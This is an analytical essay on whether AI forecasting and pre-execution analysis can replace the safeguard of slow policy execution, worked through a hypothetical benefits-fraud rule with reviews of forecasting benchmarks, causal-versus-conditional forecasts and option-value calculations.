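# Whether AI-assisted foresight can substitute for time to reflect

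## The claim that analysis before acting can replace slow execution

Governments and large companies have usually carried out big orders slowly. A ministry that changes who may receive a benefit has to write guidance, train staff, alter its computer systems and work through the files, which can take months. People complain about the wait, often with good reason. During those months, the person who gave the order thinks about it again, the first results come in, reporters find the awkward cases, and occasionally someone cancels the order. Slow execution, which means carrying out an order over weeks or months, has worked as a safeguard even where nobody designed it as one, because somebody can still change or stop the order on the way.

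AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of tasks with little supervision, can now do some of this work overnight. One response is to slow them down on purpose. Another is to make up for the lost time with AI-assisted foresight, in which AI forecasts a plan's effects, simulates how people would respond and looks for ways it could fail before anyone carries out any part of it. *The Future is Coded* (Esposito and De Cremer, 2025) makes the hopeful case that policymakers could "wind-tunnel" a housing programme, testing it in simulation to see the consequences before they happen. The paper also calls for involving the affected communities in this process, which would bring back some of the delay.

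In a hypothetical case, a newspaper reveals that a gang has been collecting disability benefits in the names of people who do not exist. The minister responsible, furious and humiliated, signs a rule that treats a claim as suspect, and stops its payments at once, if its address or bank details differ between two government databases. The rule flags 90,000 people. Staff would have needed nine months to work through the list at about 10,000 people a month, but AI agents can do it in one night.

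The minister is the principal, the person whose orders an AI system carries out. The claimants are affected parties because the plan changes their lives but they did not give the order. Some of the 90,000 are committing fraud, while others have moved house or have a daughter who manages their bank account. Nobody knows how many are in each group on the evening the order goes out.

### What the nine months could have supplied

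Officials might have thought harder about the rule and noticed that moving house produces the same mismatch as fraud. New evidence might have arrived, since the first 10,000 people cut off would have included some who could prove their claims were genuine. Claimants and their doctors might have objected with facts that no database holds, and the minister might have calmed down.

More thinking, new evidence, objections and cooler tempers all work by changing what the minister knows or how the minister judges. Apart from these effects, the nine months also gave the minister the chance to stop partway. Suppose the truth about the rule comes out after two months. Under slow execution, the ministry has cut off 20,000 people, and calling off the order spares the other 70,000. After the overnight run, the minister can learn the same truth on the same date, but by then all 90,000 have gone two months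 without the money. The ministry can repay them, but it can't reverse any evictions that followed.

*Federalist 63* (1788), one of the essays that argued for adopting the United States Constitution, defends the Senate as a body that could "suspend the blow meditated by the people against themselves" when passion or false information had carried them away. Delay gives passion time to fade, which can happen without any new facts, and gives somebody time to expose a lie.

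Rules about when a legislature or government agency may act are common throughout constitutional law. Posner and Gersen (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that these rules help correct failures of deliberation and reduce agency problems, the gaps between what officials do and what the people they serve want. On this account, slow execution can give Parliament, a court or a cabinet colleague, as well as the minister, a chance to stop an order, provided it is still being carried out when they hear about it.

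### Time on the calendar and time spent thinking

Nine months is elapsed time, which is a poor guide to how much thinking time anyone gives the matter. The minister might spend four hours on the rule between January and September, while a large team of AI agents might put in the equivalent of several thousand analyst-hours before midnight.

Further thinking looks like the easiest benefit to replace because it depends only on thinking time. Evidence is harder to replace, because analysis may predict that a claimant without income will miss the rent at the end of the month but cannot bring that date forward. Objections take as long as a letter takes to arrive and its recipient, who may be very ill, takes to answer. Anger fades over hours or days. Calendar time preserves the chance to stop only because it leaves part of the work undone.

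Waiting sometimes seems to help even when no new argument appears. Allensworth's *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty* describes how the US Supreme Court declines to change a legal rule when a scientific argument first reaches it, and later changes the rule because of that same argument. Presumably, waiting gives the Court a better idea of whether the science will hold up.

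It also matters who does the thinking. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, has proposed "scenario planning on tap", a tool that would let anyone call up plausible accounts of where a course of action might lead. In a reply to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of scenario planning objected that the written scenarios are often worth less than the exercise of making them, because much of the benefit comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while. The reader feared that if the exercise were automated, senior people would lose the skill and those with local knowledge would no longer help to draw up the options. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it shows that "analysis before acting" is ambiguous. It could mean that a minister receives an excellent brief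 or that the minister spends a week working through the problem.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for replacing delay with analysis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Delay was valuable only for what it produced.
2. AI can produce the same things before execution begins.
3. The principal will use them.
4. So the delay can go.

The premise that delay was valuable only for what it produced is false if the state owes people a hearing before taking away their income, regardless of what the hearing would reveal. Evidence about what objections achieve, and about what objectors think they are owed, is relevant to whether the premise holds.

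The claim that AI can produce the same things combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Contests between AI systems and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) indicate how much of a plan's effect anyone can foresee. Comparisons of simulated people with real ones indicate whether a model can substitute for the claimants. Trials of red-teaming (deliberately attacking one's own plan to find how it could fail) provide evidence on whether AI catches the flaws that experience would otherwise expose. Cases in which the decisive fact did not exist until later count against the claim. The relevant studies on anger concern waiting periods and how people use self-talk to calm down.

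Even a perfect warning does nothing for the claimants if the minister skips it. Whether the principal will use the analysis depends on human behavior, so the relevant studies are those of how decision-makers respond to advice they did not want.

Analysis can make the chance to stop less necessary, but it can't provide that chance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance the rule is a mistake that will come to light after two months. Slow execution then spares 21,000 people on average, which is 30 percent of the 70,000 whose payments are still running. If AI analysis catches most such mistakes beforehand and leaves only a 5 percent chance that a mistaken order goes ahead, slow execution would spare 3,500 people on average. A defender of substitution can reasonably argue that acting faster is worth the harm to those people, but only perfect forecasts would reduce their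 number to zero.

### Why the argument is better than it looks

Most of the nine months is spent waiting for a clerk to process files and a contractor to change the software. Nobody reconsiders the rule during that wait, including the minister, who has moved on to other business and has defended the policy on television. If staff would have spent three days of the nine months rethinking the rule, AI has to replace only those three days of work, which it can do in minutes.

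Slow execution also delays good orders as much as bad ones. If the minister instead wanted to restore payments to 90,000 people whom an earlier rule had cut off by mistake, nine months of careful execution would prolong their hardship, and hardly anyone would call the delay a safeguard.

Under slow execution, the ministry discovers that the rule is bad because the first 10,000 people lose their income and some of them manage to complain. If a forecast or a simulation could reveal the same flaw, those 10,000 would be spared too. This seems to me the hardest point for a defender of delay to answer, because it makes the old safeguard look like an experiment on whoever was first on the list.

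Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes one form the replacement might take. In its "deep briefing" sketch, an AI chief of staff compiles, almost at once, the kind of brief that takes a team of analysts days. It first asks the user what the decision is and what matters about it, and reads the user's email and files for background. It then looks for precedents, works out who cares about the decision and how much power they have, and estimates what might happen. It generates options, tests them for weak points and refines them. The brief compares the best options side by side, marks the system's confidence in each point, and lets the user change an assumption and rerun the analysis.

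For the minister, such a brief might well include an earlier scheme that matched databases and cut off the wrong people, and it might propose a trial on 500 claims. The system is also designed to fill gaps in the information when it can do so easily. When it can't, it works out what finding the answer would take and adds that to the options, so a good brief could recommend waiting.

Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and it describes a design but reports no test results. It names two difficulties: (1) much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words, and so hard to give to the system, and (2) language models do worse the more a situation depends on its particular details. The second difficulty applies to the disability rule, which depends almost entirely on such details.

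A brief that good also creates a danger, which *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates with an example from Chinese history. After the An Lushan Rebellion, the Tang emperors needed to get military orders to regional commanders fast. The regular bureaucracy was thorough but slow, so they used court eunuchs as messengers instead. Over time, the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and therefore which problems counted as urgent. Niu expects something similar where AI systems select the documents and write the draft. Approving a polished draft is easier than checking the record behind it, so the official who signs gradually stops judging the drafts and merely approves them. Niu proposes deliberately restoring some friction, in a form that auditors can inspect.

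Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in states with more capable and more digitised administrations, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. This finding is consistent with errors going unseen inside those administrations, but also with capable states making fewer errors.

### What foresight practitioners report

Foresight practitioners, who explore possible futures for a living, have already tried some of this. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 of them in 55 countries, with results published in the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds were using AI. Among those users, 69 percent used it to analyse or cluster trends and 63 percent used it to help develop scenarios. The benefit they reported most was saving time, at 39 percent, compared with 7 percent for better quality or scope.

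Most users kept to basic research tasks, where AI sped up the work by about 10 to 15 percent, far less than a reduction from nine months to one night. Very few teams had built AI into the whole process. The most common worry, at 30 percent, was unreliable or shallow output, and practitioners described AI as a supplement to human expertise. The OECD and the Forum also warn that the tools could speed up short-term decisions "at the expense of deep reflection".

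These figures are limited evidence because they are self-reports from mid-2025, when about half of the respondents used off-the-shelf tools, and AI has improved a great deal since. Practitioners also have an interest in the view that nobody can replace them. Experience seems to raise their opinion of the tools. Of those who had used AI for foresight, 43 percent called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16 percent of those who had not, although people who find a tool useful are also more likely to keep using it.

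### Faster advice, human deciders

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), accept much of the case for AI foresight but still think time will be short. They expect AI that can do research to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

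If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, history would run the same course, only faster. But people do not speed up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology moves at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. In the minister's case, events would happen on the same dates, but the minister would have less time to think about them.

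AI advisers would make up for some of the lost thinking time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI social scientists could anticipate the effects of policies and help governments avoid "disastrous miscalculations". They also hold that the speed of human brains and institutional schedules will continue to limit good decisions. Both can be true, because better advice does not necessarily help people take it in and act on it together any faster. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would not necessarily shorten that by much. People need time to learn the background before they can judge what an adviser tells them. Leaders may also dislike correct advice, or follow only the parts that appeal to them; officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty.

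MacAskill and Moorhouse still see a place for waiting when AI advice is available. One of their proposals is an international agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that society can use superintelligent help to work out how to govern space before anyone starts to settle it. The minister could do the same on a smaller scale by ordering the analysis tonight but not stopping any payments until people have had time to read it and reply.

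## Forecasting what a plan will do

If the minister orders the analysis tonight, the simplest thing to ask for is a forecast, which is a probability given to a stated event before its outcome is known. An adviser might say there is a 70 percent chance that at least a fifth of the 90,000 flagged people have genuine claims. Good forecasts used to be slow. A team of superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but an AI system can answer the same evening.

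### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program, often called a scaffold, that leads them through a long research process. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, has built one of the most accurate. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how the version from late 2025 worked:

1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For the disability rule, it might ask how many claimants move house each year and what happened after earlier schemes that matched databases.
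2. It runs the searches and collects up-to-date documents.
3. It filters out material that is irrelevant or old.
4. An ensemble of models (o3 and GPT-5 at the time) produces several forecasts.
5. Another language model examines the reasoning behind those forecasts and settles on a final probability.

Averaging several forecasts usually gives a more accurate result than relying on one, because some of their errors cancel out. The AI company xAI relied almost entirely on averaging. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and some search tools, had it forecast eight times and averaged the answers. In early 2026, Grok tied with Cassi's more elaborate system for second place behind the superforecasters, so the more elaborate method had no visible advantage at that point.

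AI's main strength may be how much it can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) describes an AI agent that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with the company that built the agent, but the estimate is plausible, and it supports the view that AI can replace the part of a delay that people would spend thinking.

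### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities given and what happened, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Suppose a system gives 80 percent to an event that happens and 30 percent to one that doesn't:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and a forecaster who gives 95 percent to something that never happens scores 0.90 on that question. The score is not weighted by stakes, so a mistake about a share price counts as much as an equally large mistake about evictions.

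### The dispute over parity

The best-known comparison between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model cannot have learned them in training, as Epoch AI notes.

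In early 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues equated this gap with about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would close it around November. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was between 14 and 16 percent. The data are too noisy to reveal a difference in accuracy, but this does not prove that there is none.

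Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, the first named system to do so. FRI considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about new, one-off events, while dataset questions favour whoever can look up the most data.

FRI acknowledges limits in its comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the recent AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable with time. The margins of error also overlap so much that FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published a result by early December.

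Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, published a critical reply, *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It also objects that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A reader of an earlier FRI post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model because a crowd's median usually beats its individual members. That objection has less force now that the leading systems combine several forecasts themselves.

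Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old human baseline by having its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or "bots". It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, using a score on which zero means a tie and a negative number means the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures:

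| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The choice of bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that the professionals led "by a large margin", but the two most recent seasons no longer support it. On short, clearly worded questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

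### How much the market price contributes

Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price when they answer a market question. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36 percent, so copying the price gives a respectable forecast.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked which forecasters improved on the price they had been shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did reliably better after correcting for the few that would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone, without that correction.

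Dominus also compared FRI's own runs of the same models with and without the market price. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Cassi built its system to use the price. If the system's forecast differs greatly from the market's, a language model can revise the forecast. In early 2026, this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

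*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that superforecasters added far more information. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found, according to Good Judgment, that it matched the market but relied heavily on market trackers.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports meeting the founder of a forecasting start-up who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting exchange in seven months. Alexander believes him, but many people run trading bots, and those who lose money rarely talk about it.

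This matters for the minister because nobody trades contracts on the disability rule. The score of 51.5 is not enough to conclude that AI forecasting without a market price is nearly worthless, because FRI's own runs used models without search tools, while a system like Cassi's would look for evidence. The superforecasters also saw prices. Nobody seems to have measured how well the best AI systems do on this kind of question when they can search but have no crowd forecast to consult.

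### Asking the right question

Benchmark questions already specify a precise event, a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The minister would have to write the question first. "Will payments to the flagged accounts fall by the end of the month?" is easy to answer, because the order stops those payments. An AI system could put the probability at 99 percent and be right, yet leave the minister thinking the plan works. A better question is whether the people losing the money are criminals, but someone has to decide what counts as proof and how long claimants have to provide it.

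Even a well-chosen probability may not help much by itself. De Neufville argues that people making decisions also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely, and they need to compare many alternatives. He thinks AI could be especially useful for this because it can easily answer one follow-up question after another. A minister could ask how the answer changes if the rule ignores address mismatches, or if claimants get six weeks' notice.

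These follow-ups are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens. AI seems to be weaker at them. Alexander, after talking to people at FRI, reports that the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were working on a better test. This account is second-hand and describes older systems. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, and FRI itself asks AI models for them in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which tracks the chance of various catastrophes.

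### Why "if we do it" is different from "because we do it"

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead the minister. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 equally likely futures. A large fraud gang is still active in 50 of them, and the police have broken it up in the other 50. Ministers are more likely to sign tough rules when gangs are active, so the minister signs this one in 40 of the futures with the gang and 10 of those without it. The rule has no effect on fraud. Losses are high in 70 percent of the futures with the gang and 10 percent of those without it, whether or not the minister signs.

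| Futures with high losses | Rule signed | Rule not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Gang active | 28 of 40 | 7 of 10 |
| Gang broken up | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Total | 29 of 50 (58%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The chance of high losses is 58 percent if the minister signs the rule and 22 percent if the minister doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, but they don't show that the rule causes fraud. Losses would be high in 40 of 100 futures whether the minister signed in all of them or in none. The forecasts differ because the minister is more likely to sign when a gang is active.

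Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X), the chance of Y given that X happens, and the causal one as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if somebody steps in and makes X happen. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example where the two differ. Betting market prices imply a 1/3 chance of a nuclear attack if one candidate wins an election and a 1/4 chance if the other does, although the true chance is 2/7 whoever wins.

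One remedy is to make separate forecasts for each state of the hidden cause. If the gang is active, the chance of high losses is 70 percent whether or not the minister signs, so signing no longer appears to affect losses. Each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations to forecast, so ten factors produce 1,024. Alexander notes that it would be crazy to ask people for so many forecasts, but using AI would only cost somewhat more. At least one company already tries something similar, though he knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also requires a person or system to identify the right factors.

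If the forecaster knows that the minister is signing because of a newspaper story, it learns little from the signature, which removes much of the problem in this case but not in the evidence behind the forecast. Governments usually launched earlier crackdowns when fraud was already rising, or when they had the staff to do the job well, so a system that looks up what happened afterward has to separate the effects of those crackdowns from the circumstances that led to them.

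Health researchers face the same difficulty. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* observes that people with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates but are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so researchers run randomised trials. The ministry could run one too, by applying the rule only to a random sample of the flagged claimants, but it would then have to wait for the results.

### Testing causal forecasts in a game

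Researchers can't replay the real world to see what would have happened without the order, but they can replay a game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight each other. AI models receive a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what will happen between turn 90 and turn 270. The computer then plays on and scores the forecasts. To test a causal forecast, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing and play the copy forward. So far, they have tried switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. They regard this part as a demonstration, with too little data to show how well AI predicts the effects of a decision.

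The paper has much more data on ordinary forecasts, which became less accurate the further ahead the models had to predict. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. On questions that asked for a number, such as the size of a treasury, the error grew almost fivefold. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so misunderstanding the starting position does not explain the decline.

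A companion analysis found that the models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. They forecast a level that a treasury had only a 10 percent chance of falling below, but at the longest horizons the treasury fell below it about half the time. A similar error about claimants' savings would lead the minister to badly underestimate how many could end up homeless.

Freeciv is a simplified world whose computer players follow fixed rules. The models tested included GPT-5.1 and others that are now well behind the best. Lee and colleagues also gave ten people the task, and they did little better than if they had spread their guesses evenly across the possible answers. The distant turns may be hard for anyone to predict.

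### Forecasts over years

Some effects of the disability rule would take years to appear, such as whether people who lost their homes ever recover, or whether sick people stop applying for help. There is little evidence on forecasts over such periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little to learn from them, partly because they were too vague to score. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied long-range forecasts of slow-moving variables in world politics. These are easier to forecast than most subjects because "much the same as now" is often a good guess, but it is a poor guess for an order intended to change 90,000 lives overnight.

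*Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a study of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They also came from crowds rather than AI systems. The good results from AI systems are too recent for anyone to have checked their forecasts several years later.

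Good forecasters have been proved wrong within months on fast-changing subjects. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared predictions about AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer. AI systems that make forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and that it solved one within months.

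Politics may be even harder to forecast. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed set of predictions made years in advance, and finds that the technical claims mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is only one set of predictions, but the consequences of the disability rule depend on courts, newspapers, landlords and other ministers, so predicting them means making the kind of claim that did badly. Some of these people have not yet decided what to do, and a published forecast might influence them.

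### Does AI make up for lost time?

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, published in *Strategy Science*, reports an experiment that comes close to testing the substitution argument directly. The researchers analysed results from 348 people who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. Each participant watched pitch videos for two start-ups, listed each one's strengths and weaknesses, and picked the one they thought would do better. One start-up sold a water-filter bottle and had succeeded, while the other sold a storage and charging device for power sockets and had failed. Some participants had as long as they liked, and others had three minutes per start-up, including the video. Within each group, some could consult an AI chatbot based on GPT-4o.

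| Share who picked the successful start-up | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per start-up | 54% | 65% |

The experiment leaves open whether AI makes up for lost time. Hurrying lowered the success rate by eight percentage points without AI and by only one point with it, and the hurried group with AI did slightly better than the unhurried group without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. If AI really does raise the success rate of hurried people from 54 to 65 percent, a study would need roughly 340 people in each group to detect the effect reliably, and this one had between 71 and 105. Everyone also judged the same pair of start-ups, so the experiment tested foresight on a single question.

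The effects on how people thought were much clearer. The researchers sorted each participant's reasons into categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer. Unhurried people without AI covered an average of 4.1 categories across the two start-ups. Hurried people covered 3.2 without AI and 4.2 with it, so AI made up for the time limit on this measure. However, hurried people with AI gave only about 1.5 reasons per category, compared with 2.4 for unhurried people without it.

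The AI also gave people more to take in, and those who used it in a hurry reported the most time pressure and information overload of any group. AI users remembered fewer of their own points afterwards and felt less ownership of their lists. AI also broadened people's lists much more when they had time to use it. With unlimited time, it more than doubled the number of categories they covered, to 9.4, but with three minutes it raised the number by less than a third.

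The minister would have a better system and at least a whole evening. GPT-4o was already old by 2026 standards, and the researchers told it to use only information from the videos, so it could not look for outside evidence as Cassi's system does. It also did not make the decision. A hurried participant with a strong forecaster could have copied its answer in seconds, and the minister could do the same with a forecast about the disability rule. That would save time, but a minister who had not understood the reasons would find it hard to notice if the forecast answered the wrong question.

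## Evidence that only time brings

The minister may understand the reasons behind the forecast and think it is probably right, but could still wait a couple of months before signing, until the ministry has written to a sample of the flagged people and learned how many have genuine claims. In the 1970s, economists worked out a way to compare acting now with waiting, mostly in debates about forests.

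### Where option value comes from

Option value is the value of keeping an irreversible choice open until the person making it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefit, so the efficient policy will generally restrict the project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and then compares the totals will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

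The OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why waiting can be valuable, using the example of a forest that could become farmland. Leaving the forest alone for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Someone who waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, but someone who clears it today loses that choice.

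Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the idea as a difference between two averages:

Option value = E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

E is the average over everything that might happen. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the truth and then picks the better option. In the second, the decision-maker picks the option that is better on average and cannot change it later. The first term is never smaller than the second, because someone who has learned the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it. But Fisher points out that there is no gain from postponing the decision if the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting.

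People seem to understand this without the formula. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less now if they expect to learn more before their next choice.

It is less clear how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. A small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. On average, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

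### The minister's choice in numbers

The minister's decision has the same structure as the forest example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the order gains 100 points if the rule is sound and loses 200 if it is not, where points combine money saved with harm to claimants. The minister thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rule is sound. Dropping the order is worth 0, and signing it tonight is worth less:

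0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

Waiting until the truth is known costs 10, because some fraud continues in the meantime. The minister then signs only if the rule is sound:

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

In Fisher's terms, the option value is 60, and the minister pays 10 of it for the wait.

AI offers a third choice, which is to get a forecast tonight and sign only if it is favourable. Let q be the chance that the forecast is right about the rule, whether the rule is sound or not. The minister then signs a sound rule with probability q and an unsound one with probability 1 − q:

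0.6 × q × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 200 = 140q − 80

If the forecast is 90 percent accurate, this choice is worth 46. The AI's forecast turns a losing order into a good one in a single evening, worth almost as much as waiting. The two are equal at about 92.9 percent accuracy, though nobody has measured the accuracy, q, for a rule like this one.

The result changes a great deal with the stakes and the cost of waiting:

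| Case | Value of waiting | Value of signing on a favourable forecast (90% accurate) | Accuracy needed to match waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 50 | 46 | 92.9% |
| Waiting costs 30 | 30 | 46 | 78.6% |
| An unsound rule loses 2,000 | 50 | −26 | 98.8% |

Acting on even a mediocre forecast is better than waiting when delay would do serious harm. But if a mistake would be disastrous, the minister should not sign tonight, even if a forecast that is 90 percent accurate is favourable. There is still about a 7 percent chance that the rule is unsound, and the expected loss of 140 (7 percent of 2,000) is more than the likely gain.

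So far, a good enough forecast can always beat waiting. That changes if some of the bad outcomes depend on events that have not happened yet. Suppose AI analysis finds every flaw that exists tonight, but a quarter of the bad outcomes come from later events, such as a court ruling. The overall chance of a bad outcome is 40 percent, so the minister still signs in the 10 percent of cases where the trouble comes later:

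0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 40

Perfect analysis of the present is therefore worth less than waiting, and more computing power would not change that. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever more than an eighth of the bad outcomes are due to events that are not yet settled.

These calculations assume that waiting reveals everything, which is an important bias in its favour. If the minister's judgment after the wait is instead right with probability r, waiting is worth 140r − 90, so it beats the forecast only if r is at least 7 percentage points higher than q. The calculations also assume that the forecast is free, that the minister follows it, and that nobody can undo a signed order. In reality, as the OECD notes, irreversibility comes in many degrees. Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD's example is global warming, which gets worse while governments wait for better science.

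The minister can also combine the two methods. Suppose waiting loses 30 and an unsound rule loses 2,000. Waiting in every case is worth 30. If the minister first gets a 90 percent accurate forecast, drops the order when it is unfavourable and waits only when it is favourable, the value rises to 36.6. The minister then avoids waiting on most of the unsound rules, and still catches the ones the forecast missed by waiting on the rest.

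### Events that nobody has settled yet

If the ministry doesn't know whether a claimant moved house last year, an AI agent with access to the right records might find the tenancy agreement tonight. But no record can show whether a court will suspend the rule in March, because no judge has heard the case yet. AI can estimate the odds of each ruling, perhaps very well, but a minister who waits until April can act on the ruling itself.

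Detailed weather forecasts are also limited, conventionally to about two weeks, because the weather is chaotic. Tiny differences in its starting state grow into large differences in later weather, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous as the "butterfly effect". So the minister can't find out tonight whether a cold spell will arrive in the month when claimants have no money for heating.

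Such limits can change. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful weather predictions at least 33 days ahead. These were hindcasts, or predictions of weather that had already happened, so the researchers could adjust the starting conditions using the weather that followed. They showed that starting conditions good enough for such predictions exist, but a forecaster would have to find them without knowing the outcome.

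AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026), earlier tests found that some models, including Aurora, did not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors.

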